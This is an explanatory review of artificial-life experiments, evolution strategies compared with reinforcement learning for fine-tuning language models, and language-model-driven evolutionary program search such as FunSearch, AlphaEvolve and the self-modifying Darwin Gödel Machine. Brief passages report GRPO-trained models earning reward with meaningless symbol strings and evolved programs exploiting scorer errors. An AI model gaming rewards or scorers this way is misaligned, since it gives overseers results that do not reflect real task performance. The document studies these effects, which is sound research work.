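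Programs are 64 bytes long, so the value 64 makes it easy to line up the original with the place for the copy. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful search method. When they also blocked the system from building long copied sequences out of shorter ones, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. Self-copiers could therefore appear without the kind of gradual assembly from parts that produced EQU in Avida.

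The table also supports the narrower claim that interaction beats random search when neither has any help, by a factor of 6 for new random programs and 88 for mutation at this rate. Random search does better once somebody adjusts its mix of bytes. Making half of them instructions requires very little insight, but adding 64 requires knowing how a self-copier works. The same adjustment might also speed up the soup.

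#### What happened after copying began

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran random programs on an emulated Z80, a real processor design. The first self-copiers to spread used the processor's stack and formed a mixture of coexisting types. Self-copiers that used a faster instruction for copying blocks of memory later replaced them. In the language Forth, several variants were still competing after 20,000 steps. These innovations were all ways of copying.

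In some worlds, even simpler copiers took over. When only copying is rewarded, short and fast copiers usually win. On an emulated Intel 8080 processor, the winner always seems to have been two bytes, repeated. In Coreworld, an earlier system, a copier of two instructions often took over, and more complex ones that researchers had planted died out. Walter Fontana's experiments with interacting functions often ended with copies of the function that returns its input unchanged, so in some runs he banned it. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU also tended toward smaller genomes and faster generations.

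### How to tell whether anything new is evolving

A simulation can keep changing without producing anything new, and its output may be too large for anyone to inspect. Misra (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Observing Evolution in Artificial-Life Forms*, points out that researchers generally can't know beforehand what will emerge, so they can't write a program in advance to look for it. Organisms are easier to detect in Avida because its designers defined what counts as one. In a world of patterns on a grid, an observer has to decide which cells belong together, whether two patterns are the same individual at different times, and which patterns are parents of others. Misra treats this detection as a computational problem that requires its own computing resources.

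Researchers have therefore tried indirect measures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used what they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = bits per byte implied by byte frequencies − bits per byte after compression

Random bytes need about 8 bits each, whether estimated from byte frequencies or with a compressor, so the difference is about zero. A soup containing only zeros also gives a difference of zero. If identical copies of a program with 64 different bytes fill the soup, the frequencies imply 6 bits per byte, but a compressor needs almost none, so the difference is close to 6. The measure therefore distinguishes ordered programs from both random bytes and a single repeated byte. But it would stay close to 6 if the same program filled the soup forever, so a high value doesn't mean that evolution is continuing.

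Mirmomeni and colleagues measured how much information an Avida genome holds about its environment. A position where only one of the 26 instructions works holds 4.7 bits, just as a DNA site where only one letter works holds 2 bits. They found that selection increases the genome's total in a fixed environment. This measure tracks adaptation, but a population could raise it by perfecting abilities it already has, without evolving new ones.

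Enhanced POET comes closest to measuring novelty directly. It counts a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far, and the system later solves it. Neither random noise nor endless repetition of easy courses can raise this count. To judge whether two courses differ, the system ranks all the walkers on each one and compares the rankings. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground and first among high stumps. This general test took about 82% more training steps than one designed for stumps and gaps.

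Even so, every qualifying course counts equally, whether it is a new arrangement of bumps that calls for a slightly different gait or the first course that requires jumping. The method also needs a definition of success, which Tierra and the BFF soup don't have.

In 2024 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, working with the company Sakana AI, took a more recent approach, using trained models that relate images to text to evaluate simulations from several families of artificial life. In one search, they looked for simulations whose images kept changing in ways the model measured as new, and found some among cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple local rules. Automating the evaluation makes large searches practical, but the results depend on which differences between images the model has learned to detect. It might not detect a change in how a pattern works if the pattern looks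 the same.

### Why novelty stalls

#### Too little computation

These experiments were tiny compared with natural evolution, and some stopped while new things were still appearing. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, and in BFF a takeover could happen at any point in a run. More computing would probably have produced more in both cases.

Faster hardware would not have helped the original POET much, since it gained little from the last 40,000 of its 60,000 iterations. It also looks unlikely to help with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no self-copiers in SUBLEQ after billions of executions. The shortest they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular program is about 1 in 10^60. Other self-copiers surely exist, but they would have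 to be extraordinarily common for one to turn up by chance, even on faster hardware.

#### Worlds that are too simple

A simulated world can run out of new abilities for organisms to evolve. Avida rewarded nine functions, and the population whose family tree Lenski and colleagues traced was performing all nine by the end. After that, an organism could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. POET's walkers could only walk, and their terrain was made from a few types of obstacle.

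The best evidence for this explanation is the comparison between the two versions of POET. The enhanced version had more varied courses and kept producing novelty for longer. But it also changed how the system measures novelty and moves walkers between courses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Nobody has shown how much longer novelty lasts as a world becomes richer, and richer worlds take more computation to simulate.

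#### The wrong encoding

The same world can be easy or hard to search depending on how programs or designs are encoded. In Forth, almost every soup produced a takeover within 1,000 rounds, whereas 60% of BFF soups had none after 16,000. This version of Forth has a self-copier only one byte long. Avida's designers made its jumps go to a matching pattern of instructions instead of a numbered position, because a single inserted instruction would otherwise send many jumps to the wrong place.

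This is strong evidence that encoding affects how much search it takes to find something new. It is weaker evidence about stalling, because a good encoding can also make a trivial self-copier easy to find, after which little else happens. Some researchers suspect that evolution stalls because the rules are fixed. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts BFF, where the interpreter never changes, with Nils Barricelli's early experiments, where the rules of interaction varied. Hannun likewise proposes letting the means of reproduction and the mapping from genome to organism evolve too. Organisms in Tierra and Avida can already modify how they copy themselves, but this alone has not produced lasting novelty.

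#### Fixed goals

There is good evidence that a single fixed goal can block a search. EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded. In the enhanced POET experiments, neither the RL algorithm PPO nor the evolution strategy POET uses to train its walkers could solve the late courses when trained on them directly with as much computation as POET had used.

Removing the fixed goal is not enough, though. The original POET kept generating new goals and still levelled off, as did Tierra, which had no goal. A fixed environment doesn't always stop progress either. Lenski's bacteria kept improving in one, although they mostly got better at what they could already do.

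The four explanations probably apply at different stages. A poor encoding can prevent a search from starting, as in SUBLEQ, and so can a single distant goal if no first step toward it is rewarded. Once a search has started, the variety of the world seems to limit how far it can go, and the amount of computation seems to determine how quickly it gets there. If so, a large simulation of evolution could still fail because its designers left out the intermediate problems that make each new ability useful.

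## Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

POET improved its walkers with an evolution strategy, while the hide-and-seek agents used reinforcement learning. Researchers have compared the two methods on identical tasks, first on video games and simulated robots, and since 2025 on large language models. These comparisons show how using only scores hurts a search, and sometimes helps it.

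### One step of each method

An evolution strategy (ES) that tests its perturbations in opposite pairs estimates the slope of the score as

g = (1/N) · Σ εᵢ · [F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)] / 2σ

and then changes the weights θ by α · g. N is the number of pairs, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before.

Suppose that the walking robot's controller has only two weights, a and b, and that the robot walks 10 − (a − 3)² − (b − 1)² metres. The algorithm doesn't know this formula and can only measure distances. The weights start at 1 and 2, which gives a walk of 5 metres. With σ = 0.1 and two random perturbations, the results are:

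| Perturbation ε | Distance with σε added | Distance with σε subtracted | Difference divided by 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 5.29 m | 4.69 m | 3.0 |
| (−0.2, 1.2) | 4.67 m | 5.31 m | −3.2 |

Multiplying each perturbation by the number in the last column and averaging gives g = (1.82, −1.17). With α = 0.1, the weights become 1.18 and 1.88, and the robot walks 5.9 metres. The true slopes at the starting point are 4 and −2, so the estimate has the right signs, but it is too small and its direction is slightly off. More pairs would make it more accurate.

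A policy-gradient step, the basis of many RL algorithms, keeps the weights fixed during the walk and randomises the actions. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and multiplies a sensor reading of 2, so the controller aims for a joint angle of 1.0. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 happens to make the angle 1.1, and the walk is 3 metres longer than average. The update is

change in weight = α · 3 · (1.1 − 1.0)/0.2² · 2 = 15α

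With α = 0.001, the weight rises to 0.515. The next time the sensor reads 2, the controller aims for 1.03, which is closer to the angle it used in the good walk. The algorithm adds up one such term for each action. The final factor of 2 is the weight's effect on the intended angle. Backpropagation calculates this effect for every weight at once. An evolution strategy doesn't use this factor, so each weight's effect has to be estimated from the scores.

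### Games and simulated robots in 2017

Salimans and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, on Atari video games. The evolution strategy matched A3C's final performance on most games but used 3 to 10 times as much data. It needed about a third as much computation per unit of data, so its total computation was about one to three times A3C's.

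An hour of training with evolution strategies (ES) on many processors took about as much computation as a published one-day run of A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm. ES scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. On simulated robots, ES matched TRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, using at most 10 times as much data.

ES was easy to run in parallel because the machines exchanged very little information. Every machine had the random seeds of all the others, so it could recreate their perturbations and needed to receive only their scores. In a policy-gradient method, the machines have to exchange whole gradients, with one number for every weight.

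ES was unreliable at first. On some Atari games, random changes to the weights produced players that repeated one action whatever was on the screen, so the search could not use their scores to improve. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by normalising the signals inside the network, which made its actions more sensitive to small changes in the image. ES also explored differently from TRPO. Some simulated humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways or backwards, which never happened with TRPO.

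These networks had at most a few million weights. Researchers generally expected ES to become hopeless with billions of weights because, in theory, the penalty for using only scores grows with the number of directions in weight space that affect the score.

### Fine-tuning a language model with thirty perturbations

A large language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, often with RL. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model generates a group of answers to the same question. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the words of the better answers more likely.

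Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES instead to change every weight in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Each update tested 30 perturbed copies of the model on the same 200 questions. A run had 500 updates, so it generated 3 million answers, the same total as each RL run.

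ES raised average accuracy across seven models from 8% to 44%, while the better of two GRPO versions reached 29% and PPO reached 26%. ES usually matched the RL methods' accuracy with less than a fifth as many answers, although in 2017 it had been less sample-efficient than RL. It also needed little more memory than running the model, because the program could recreate each perturbation from its seed and never had to store gradients.

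Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned high rewards by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for moving away from the original model was small or zero. Models trained with ES did not do this, and their results varied much less between runs. But the experiment used two training questions and eight test questions, so it is only weak evidence about reward hacking in general.

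#### A retest with a stronger baseline

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with Qiu and colleagues' ES code and another implementation of GRPO. They used two small models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points. The results of the two teams on Countdown were:

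| Model | Experiment | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO results differ far more between the teams than the ES results. This suggests Qiu and colleagues' baseline was weak, although they tried four combinations of settings for each model and RL algorithm. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes. They also report the best validation accuracy during training, while Qiu and colleagues report test accuracy at the end. The claim that ES beats RL on Countdown therefore looks doubtful, but ES clearly works on models of this size.

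Abdi and colleagues also tested whether the Qwen model kept its earlier skill at choosing sensible endings for short descriptions of everyday events. With ES, accuracy on Countdown had almost stopped rising by about 200 updates, but accuracy on the earlier skill kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, accuracy on the earlier skill stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them.

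This seems to conflict with the short-answer experiment, in which ES changed the model's output less than GRPO did for a similar reward, but the two teams measured different things. Qiu and colleagues looked at answers to eight simple questions. Those answers could stay much the same while the model lost other abilities. Abdi and colleagues tested only one earlier skill and used populations of 30. Larger populations would reduce the noise.

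### Cheaper perturbations and larger populations

Testing thousands of different perturbations is slow if each one is a complete set of random numbers, because the hardware spends most of its time moving those numbers around. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation from much shorter lists. EGGROLL can perturb all 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 table with two lists of 4,096 random numbers, by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other.

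Such a perturbation has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. A single perturbation can change the weights only in very restricted patterns, but the average of many can change them in any pattern. The method increased training speed more than a hundredfold for models with a billion weights when the population was large. At best, a model being trained this way generated text 91% as fast as one that was not being trained.

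Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on the same hardware for the same amount of time. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL needed less memory, so it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. If every update used one full batch, EGGROLL generated about 630,000 answers and GRPO about 59,000. EGGROLL also did better with a model of 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same calculation for that test gives 2.1 million answers for EGGROLL and 87,000 for GRPO.

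EGGROLL therefore did better on elapsed time, even though it generated 11 to 24 times as many answers. Using recurrent networks helped, because they need little memory for each answer. The two methods performed about equally on ordinary Transformer models.

Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on one mathematics competition, from 7% to 33% on another and from 11% to 13% on a third. They had no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory with its usual optimiser.

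#### Looking for flatter ground

Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, criticised the use of 200 training questions as a single fixed batch, and instead trained on GSM8K with a standard split and small shuffled batches. They argued that plain ES tends to settle on narrow peaks, where a model does well on its training questions but less well on new ones. To steer the search towards broad, flat regions, their method first uses one population to take a small step in the direction that lowers the reward. It then tests a second population there and applies the resulting update to the original weights.

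The tests covered seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights and used populations of 40 or 60 perturbations. ESSAM-F is a faster version with a smaller first population.

| Method | Average accuracy on GSM8K, seven models | Memory, 8-billion model | Training time, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.1% | | |
| Plain ES | 76.0% | 21 GiB | |
| ESSAM | 78.3% | 21 GiB | 233 hours |
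| ESSAM-F | 78.0% | 21 GiB | 113 hours |
| PPO | 77.7% | 314 GiB | |
| GRPO | 78.3% | 219 GiB | 105 hours |

Plain ES came last of the trained methods here too, which agrees with the retest by Abdi and colleagues. ESSAM matched GRPO with a tenth of the memory, but took 1.8 times as long in total across all seven models. The clearest advantage of ES in these studies is its lower memory use, which lets a laboratory with one graphics processor fine-tune a model that would otherwise need several.

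### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

For a score that changes linearly near the current weights, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the exact error of an ES estimate. With d weights, N pairs of ordinary random perturbations and a true gradient of length G, the average squared error is

(d + 1)/N · G²

Rank-one perturbations make the error only 0.098% worse for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. With either kind of perturbation, the error for a model with 7.6 billion weights and N = 30 is about 16,000 times as long as the gradient, so almost all of each update is noise.

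The update can still work if only a few directions affect the task, as with the robot whose walk depended on 20 combinations of weights. If 20 directions matter for Countdown, the squared error along them is 21/30 of G², so the error is about 0.8 times as long as the gradient. This estimate is rough but still useful, and much of its error averages out over hundreds of updates.

Nobody has shown that the number is as low as 20. Qiu and colleagues suggest low dimensionality only as a possible explanation. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites later work which found that the score has curvature in only a few directions during fine-tuning, and says that this helps explain why small populations succeed.

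Kaya and Hashemi also replaced opposite pairs with single tests, comparing each score with the average of the others, so the same number of tests covered twice as many directions. This halved the squared error of the slope estimate, but with the same number of tests and updates, the final accuracy hardly changed. When they used the saved time for more updates, a model with 14 billion weights completed 523 updates instead of 200 in about 29 hours, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 53% instead of 45%. In these experiments, a rough estimate of the slope seems to have been good enough, and making more updates helped more than improving the estimate.

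The same picture may explain the forgetting. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, the noise changes a typical weight by about 0.00009 per update. Over 500 updates, these random changes add up to about 0.002, twice the size of the test perturbations. Qiu and colleagues found that the weight changes in most of their models looked almost the same as a random walk. Moving the weights in a direction that has no effect on Countdown may still affect another skill, and the Countdown score doesn't prevent the weights from drifting that way.

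The model also performs badly if the random changes are too large. When Kaya and Hashemi made them four times larger in two small models, the average reward fell by 70% to 100%.

### Why this is not training from scratch

The scores in one of Qiu and colleagues' runs contained at most about 14 kilobytes of information, ignoring a small bonus for correct formatting. The run scored 15,000 perturbed models on 200 questions each. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a score has 201 possible values and carries at most 7.7 bits, so all the scores together carry at most about 115,000 bits. This might be enough to make a model use an ability it nearly has, but not to teach it English and arithmetic.

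The models had already been pretrained by gradient descent before ES fine-tuned them. Four of the seven belong to the Qwen2.5 family, whose developers report training on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token, pretraining the version with 7.6 billion weights took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning it with ES takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP if each question and its answer together average 1,000 tokens. On that assumption, pretraining used about 18,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning with ES.

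A network with random weights would also get almost every Countdown question wrong, so the search would have no slope to follow.

Text prediction gives a smoother score, and Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a small language model from scratch. The model had six layers, used only 8-bit integers and predicted text one character at a time. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. A population of two did much worse.

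The largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The two networks were also of different kinds, and the Transformer was trained with plain gradient descent rather than the better optimisers that most developers use. Both results are poor by ordinary standards, since the file compressor gzip typically stores English text in less than 3 bits per byte. The experiment shows that ES can begin to learn language from scratch with a lot of compute, but not how the compute needed would grow for a useful model, which would have far more to learn.

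ES does better when training from scratch on small control problems. Sarkar and colleagues tested it with three-layer networks on 16 games and simulated control tasks, and the low-rank version matched or beat ordinary ES on 14 of them. These tasks are more like the 2017 tasks than like learning a language.

### Machine experience and a human lifetime

Both methods usually need far more experience than a person does. The best-known figures come from game-playing systems trained with RL and from the amount of text used to pretrain language models.

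| System | Experience | A person, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games in 9 hours | 110,000 games, at 10 a day for 30 years |
| AlphaStar, *StarCraft II* | up to 200 years of play per agent | 1.1 years, for 10,000 hours of practice |
| OpenAI Five, *Dota 2* | 45,000 years of play in 10 months | 1.1 years, for 10,000 hours of practice |
| Qwen2.5, language | up to 18 trillion tokens | under 100 million words by about age 13 |

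Secondary accounts conflict on how many training games AlphaZero played in Go because DeepMind published two totals. The 2017 preprint gives 21 million, and the 2018 paper in *Science* gives 140 million for a longer run. The figure of 200 years for AlphaStar comes from DeepMind's January 2019 announcement and describes an earlier version than the one in *Nature* that autumn. It also excludes the human games that AlphaStar first learned to imitate.

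The human figures also leave out the abilities people have before they start playing. A new *Dota 2* player can already see, plan and read the instructions, thanks partly to childhood and partly to evolution. OpenAI Five began with random weights, although it didn't have to learn to see because it received the state of the game as numbers. The 40,000-fold difference between its experience and a professional's therefore exaggerates how much worse it was at learning, but nobody knows by how much.

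The size of the gap depends on the RL algorithm. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, learned Atari games from two hours of play each, about as long as the human tester had practised in the standard comparison. Its median score across 26 games was slightly above the tester's. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, so it did more computation for each moment of play. It started with no knowledge of the games, whereas the tester could already recognise a ladder or a ball. But these are simple games, and its scores ranged from far below the human level to far above it.

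In language, the gap is still very large. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child's amount of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen2.5 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many, assuming three quarters of a word per token. Yann LeCun objects that text is only a small part of a child's experience. He estimates that about 10^15 bytes have passed through a four-year-old's optic nerves, about 50 times the amount of text data used to train a large model. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak, so visual data probably accounts for only part of the difference.

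OpenAI Five had 1,400 times as many years of experience as a 32-year-old human, but optimising its network took only a fifteenth of the computation that Cotra estimates a human brain performs in 32 years. Her estimate is about 10^24 FLOP, which is a billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. The 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP in her framework is higher because it allows for machines learning less efficiently than brains. OpenAI reports 770 petaflop/s-days for optimising the network, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the computation for running the games. Each year of play took very little computation because the network was tiny compared with a brain.

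Pretraining the Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights took roughly one human lifetime's worth of computation on this estimate. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP according to Meta, which is about 38 lifetimes' worth. These ratios depend on the assumed speed of the brain. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, Llama's training used 3,800 lifetimes' worth, and if it performs 10^17 FLOP/s, less than half a lifetime's worth.

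## Evolutionary search with language models proposing the changes

A language model can also propose the mutations in an evolutionary search. The search usually evolves a computer program, while the model's weights stay fixed, unlike in the fine-tuning experiments with evolution strategies. Such searches have beaten published results in mathematics and computing, sometimes after only a few hundred trials. Whether they are more efficient than biological evolution depends largely on how much of the model's training one counts as part of the search.

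### How the loop works

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, set the pattern. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on the cap set problem. In eight dimensions, the task is to choose as many lists of eight numbers as possible, where each number is 0, 1 or 2 and no three lists add up to zero (counting 3 as 0). There are 6,561 lists to choose from. The researchers wrote a fixed program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. Only the function that sets the priorities evolves. At first it gives every list a priority of zero. The search then repeats four steps:

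1. The system keeps a store of working programs, divided into separate populations called islands. It picks an island and then two programs from it, favouring short programs with high scores.
2. It puts both programs into a prompt, with the worse one first, and the language model writes the next version.
3. A scorer runs the new program and counts the lists in the resulting set. The system discards programs that crash, take too long or break the rule.
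4. The new program joins the store. From time to time, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them with a copy of a good program from another island.

High-scoring programs appear in more prompts, so they leave more descendants. The islands preserve diversity because a program that does well on one can't immediately displace the programs on the others.

FunSearch found a set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. The search used on the order of a million programs, but only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. If each run generated a million programs, the search needed about 35 million programs per success on average.

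### Informed edits and random ones

Random changes to a program usually break it or do nothing useful. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the language model's edits as deliberate, since the model reads the parent program, reasons about how it works and proposes a targeted change.

The FunSearch team tested how much the language model helps by replacing it with random mutations, such as inserting an operation or swapping one variable for another. They used a related problem whose best possible answer is a set of 3,003 lists. With the language model, two of five runs found the full set within about 2.5 million programs. With random mutations, every run stayed at least 240 lists short, even after more than 50 million programs, according to the supplement to the FunSearch paper. The researchers had adjusted the random mutations by hand to bring the best known programs within reach, which favored random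 mutation in the comparison. Random mutation still did better than they expected, which they credit to the fixed program and the evolutionary loop.

Informed edits can also narrow a search. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models mutate programs in repeated chains without selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure the chain had already visited. A standard random operator, which replaces one branch of a program with another, showed no comparable tendency. This may be why developers put so much work into diversity. ShinkaEvolve, for example, compares each proposed program with those already on its island and discards near-duplicates before scoring.

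### AlphaEvolve and its successors

In May 2025 DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a more general system. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it can edit hundreds of lines of code in any language and typically needs thousands of samples from the language model, compared with millions for FunSearch. It shows the model the scores of earlier programs, and it can reject weak candidates with tests that need little computation before running more demanding ones.

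AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had found a method for complex numbers that used fewer and could also be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by evolving a program that uses gradients to search for such methods. Fifteen successive mutations changed the program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error. Each trial therefore included a search of its own, much as an animal learns during its life.

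Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, though often by very little. In one case it arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Google also adopted a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

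Sakana AI released an open-source system designed to use fewer trials. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested it on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's result after trying 150 programs.

*GEPA* (2025) applies the same idea to prompts, the written instructions for a language model. The model reads records of its own attempts, including its reasoning and any tool output, then describes what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA scored higher than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used 24,000 attempts, while using up to 35 times fewer. Unlike natural selection, GEPA can learn from the details of each attempt as well as from its score. But it changes only the instructions, so it can draw out abilities that the model already has but can't add much to them.

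In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the candidates are coding agents, each made up of a language model and a program that lets it read, edit and run code. An agent modifies its own program, then the system tests the new agent on coding tasks and, if it works, adds it to an archive of possible parents. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses tests instead of proofs.

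| System | Task | Candidates | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Cap set in eight dimensions | about 10^6 | 512 | 496, previous record |
| AlphaEvolve | Multiplying 4 × 4 complex tables | thousands | 48 multiplications | 49, Strassen's method |
| ShinkaEvolve | Packing 26 circles | 150 | 2.63598 | 2.63586, AlphaEvolve |
| GEPA | Prompts for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | not comparable, since it counts attempts | 12 percentage points higher | MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser |
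| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench) | 80 iterations | 50% solved | 20%, initial agent |

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model and its rules for choosing parents fixed during the search. Later systems relax the second restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, favours agents whose descendants do well.

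### Does the evolutionary part matter?

In tests by their developers, three of these systems did better with evolution than by asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best. Independent sampling might have done as well if the systems' results came mainly from the model's knowledge. None of five FunSearch runs solved the 3,003-list problem when the model always saw the original prompt. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and sphere packing when each prompt contained only the initial program. In the ShinkaEvolve experiments on circle packing, independent sampling did worse than both methods that favored better programs as parents.

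Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One simple method, independent sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The other showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. This second method has inheritance but no selection, except in the final choice of the best program. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 programming-contest problems, with 50 programs each.

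Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and a small budget may hide the benefit of evolution. On the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the simple methods reached 438, both far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its higher score doesn't show that its search method was better.

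#### Paying for tokens instead of proposals

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. They compared each method's 40 runs of 200 proposals per task with 8,000 independent samples. An evolutionary proposal used about 28,000 tokens on average because its prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent sample used about 5,000. The same 28 million tokens can therefore produce about 1,000 proposals or 5,600 independent samples.

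At equal token cost, evolution won 11 of the 15 comparisons by 5% or less, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won the other three by 23% to 28%. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think a long series of improvements helps on this problem, while on the others a fresh attempt is nearly as good.

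Switching from proposals to tokens reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%, a smaller effect than the title suggests. Removing programs that had exploited errors in a scorer made a much larger difference, cutting one method's advantage from a factor of five to 2%.

Small percentages can matter in these tasks. Evolution beat sampling by 1% to 4% on circle packing, where AlphaEvolve's entire improvement on the previous record was less than 0.1%. Evolution was also still improving when the comparison ended, whereas sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds. Token counts leave out the computing needed to score candidates. If each score takes hours of computing, a method that needs six times as many candidates may use more computing overall.

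The strength of the model probably affects the result too. Oved and colleagues mainly used GPT-5 mini, a small model. Gideoni and colleagues used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their independent sampling came within 0.2% of the best circle packing. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a gradual search plausibly adds less when the model can get close in one attempt. Evolution seems most useful when reaching a good solution takes several improvements on what the model would write unaided.

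Rankings of the evolutionary methods against each other are unreliable. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and a similar system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems at matched budgets. But *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of three methods can change with the number of runs. On one task, the method that ranked last after a single run ranked first after 40.

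### Charging for what the model already knows

ShinkaEvolve needed 150 programs to pack circles, while Lenski's successful flask produced 2.4 × 10^12 cells before its bacteria could use citrate. Both counts leave out what each search started with. The bacteria already had a working genome, and the language models had already learned from a large amount of human writing, including code.

A rough calculation shows how much the inheritance matters. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, which takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and that training it took 10^25 FLOP. At Oved and colleagues' average of 28,000 tokens per proposal, 150 proposals take 4.2 million tokens, or about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Adding more of the inheritance gives very different totals:

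| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The search's own use of the model | 8 × 10^17 |
| A share of training, if the model processes 10^14 tokens in its working life | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| A share of training, if only 1,000 searches ever use the model | 10^22 |
| All of the training | 10^25 |
| All of the training, and the writing of the training text | 5 × 10^28 |
| The evolution of the people who wrote the text | 10^41 |

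The figure for writing assumes 18 trillion tokens of text, the amount used to train Qwen2.5, written at 1,000 words an hour by people whose brains each perform 10^15 FLOP/s. It leaves out the writers' education and the research behind what they wrote. It also treats all the text as newly written by people, though some is repeated or machine-generated. The last row uses Cotra's estimate for all nervous systems.

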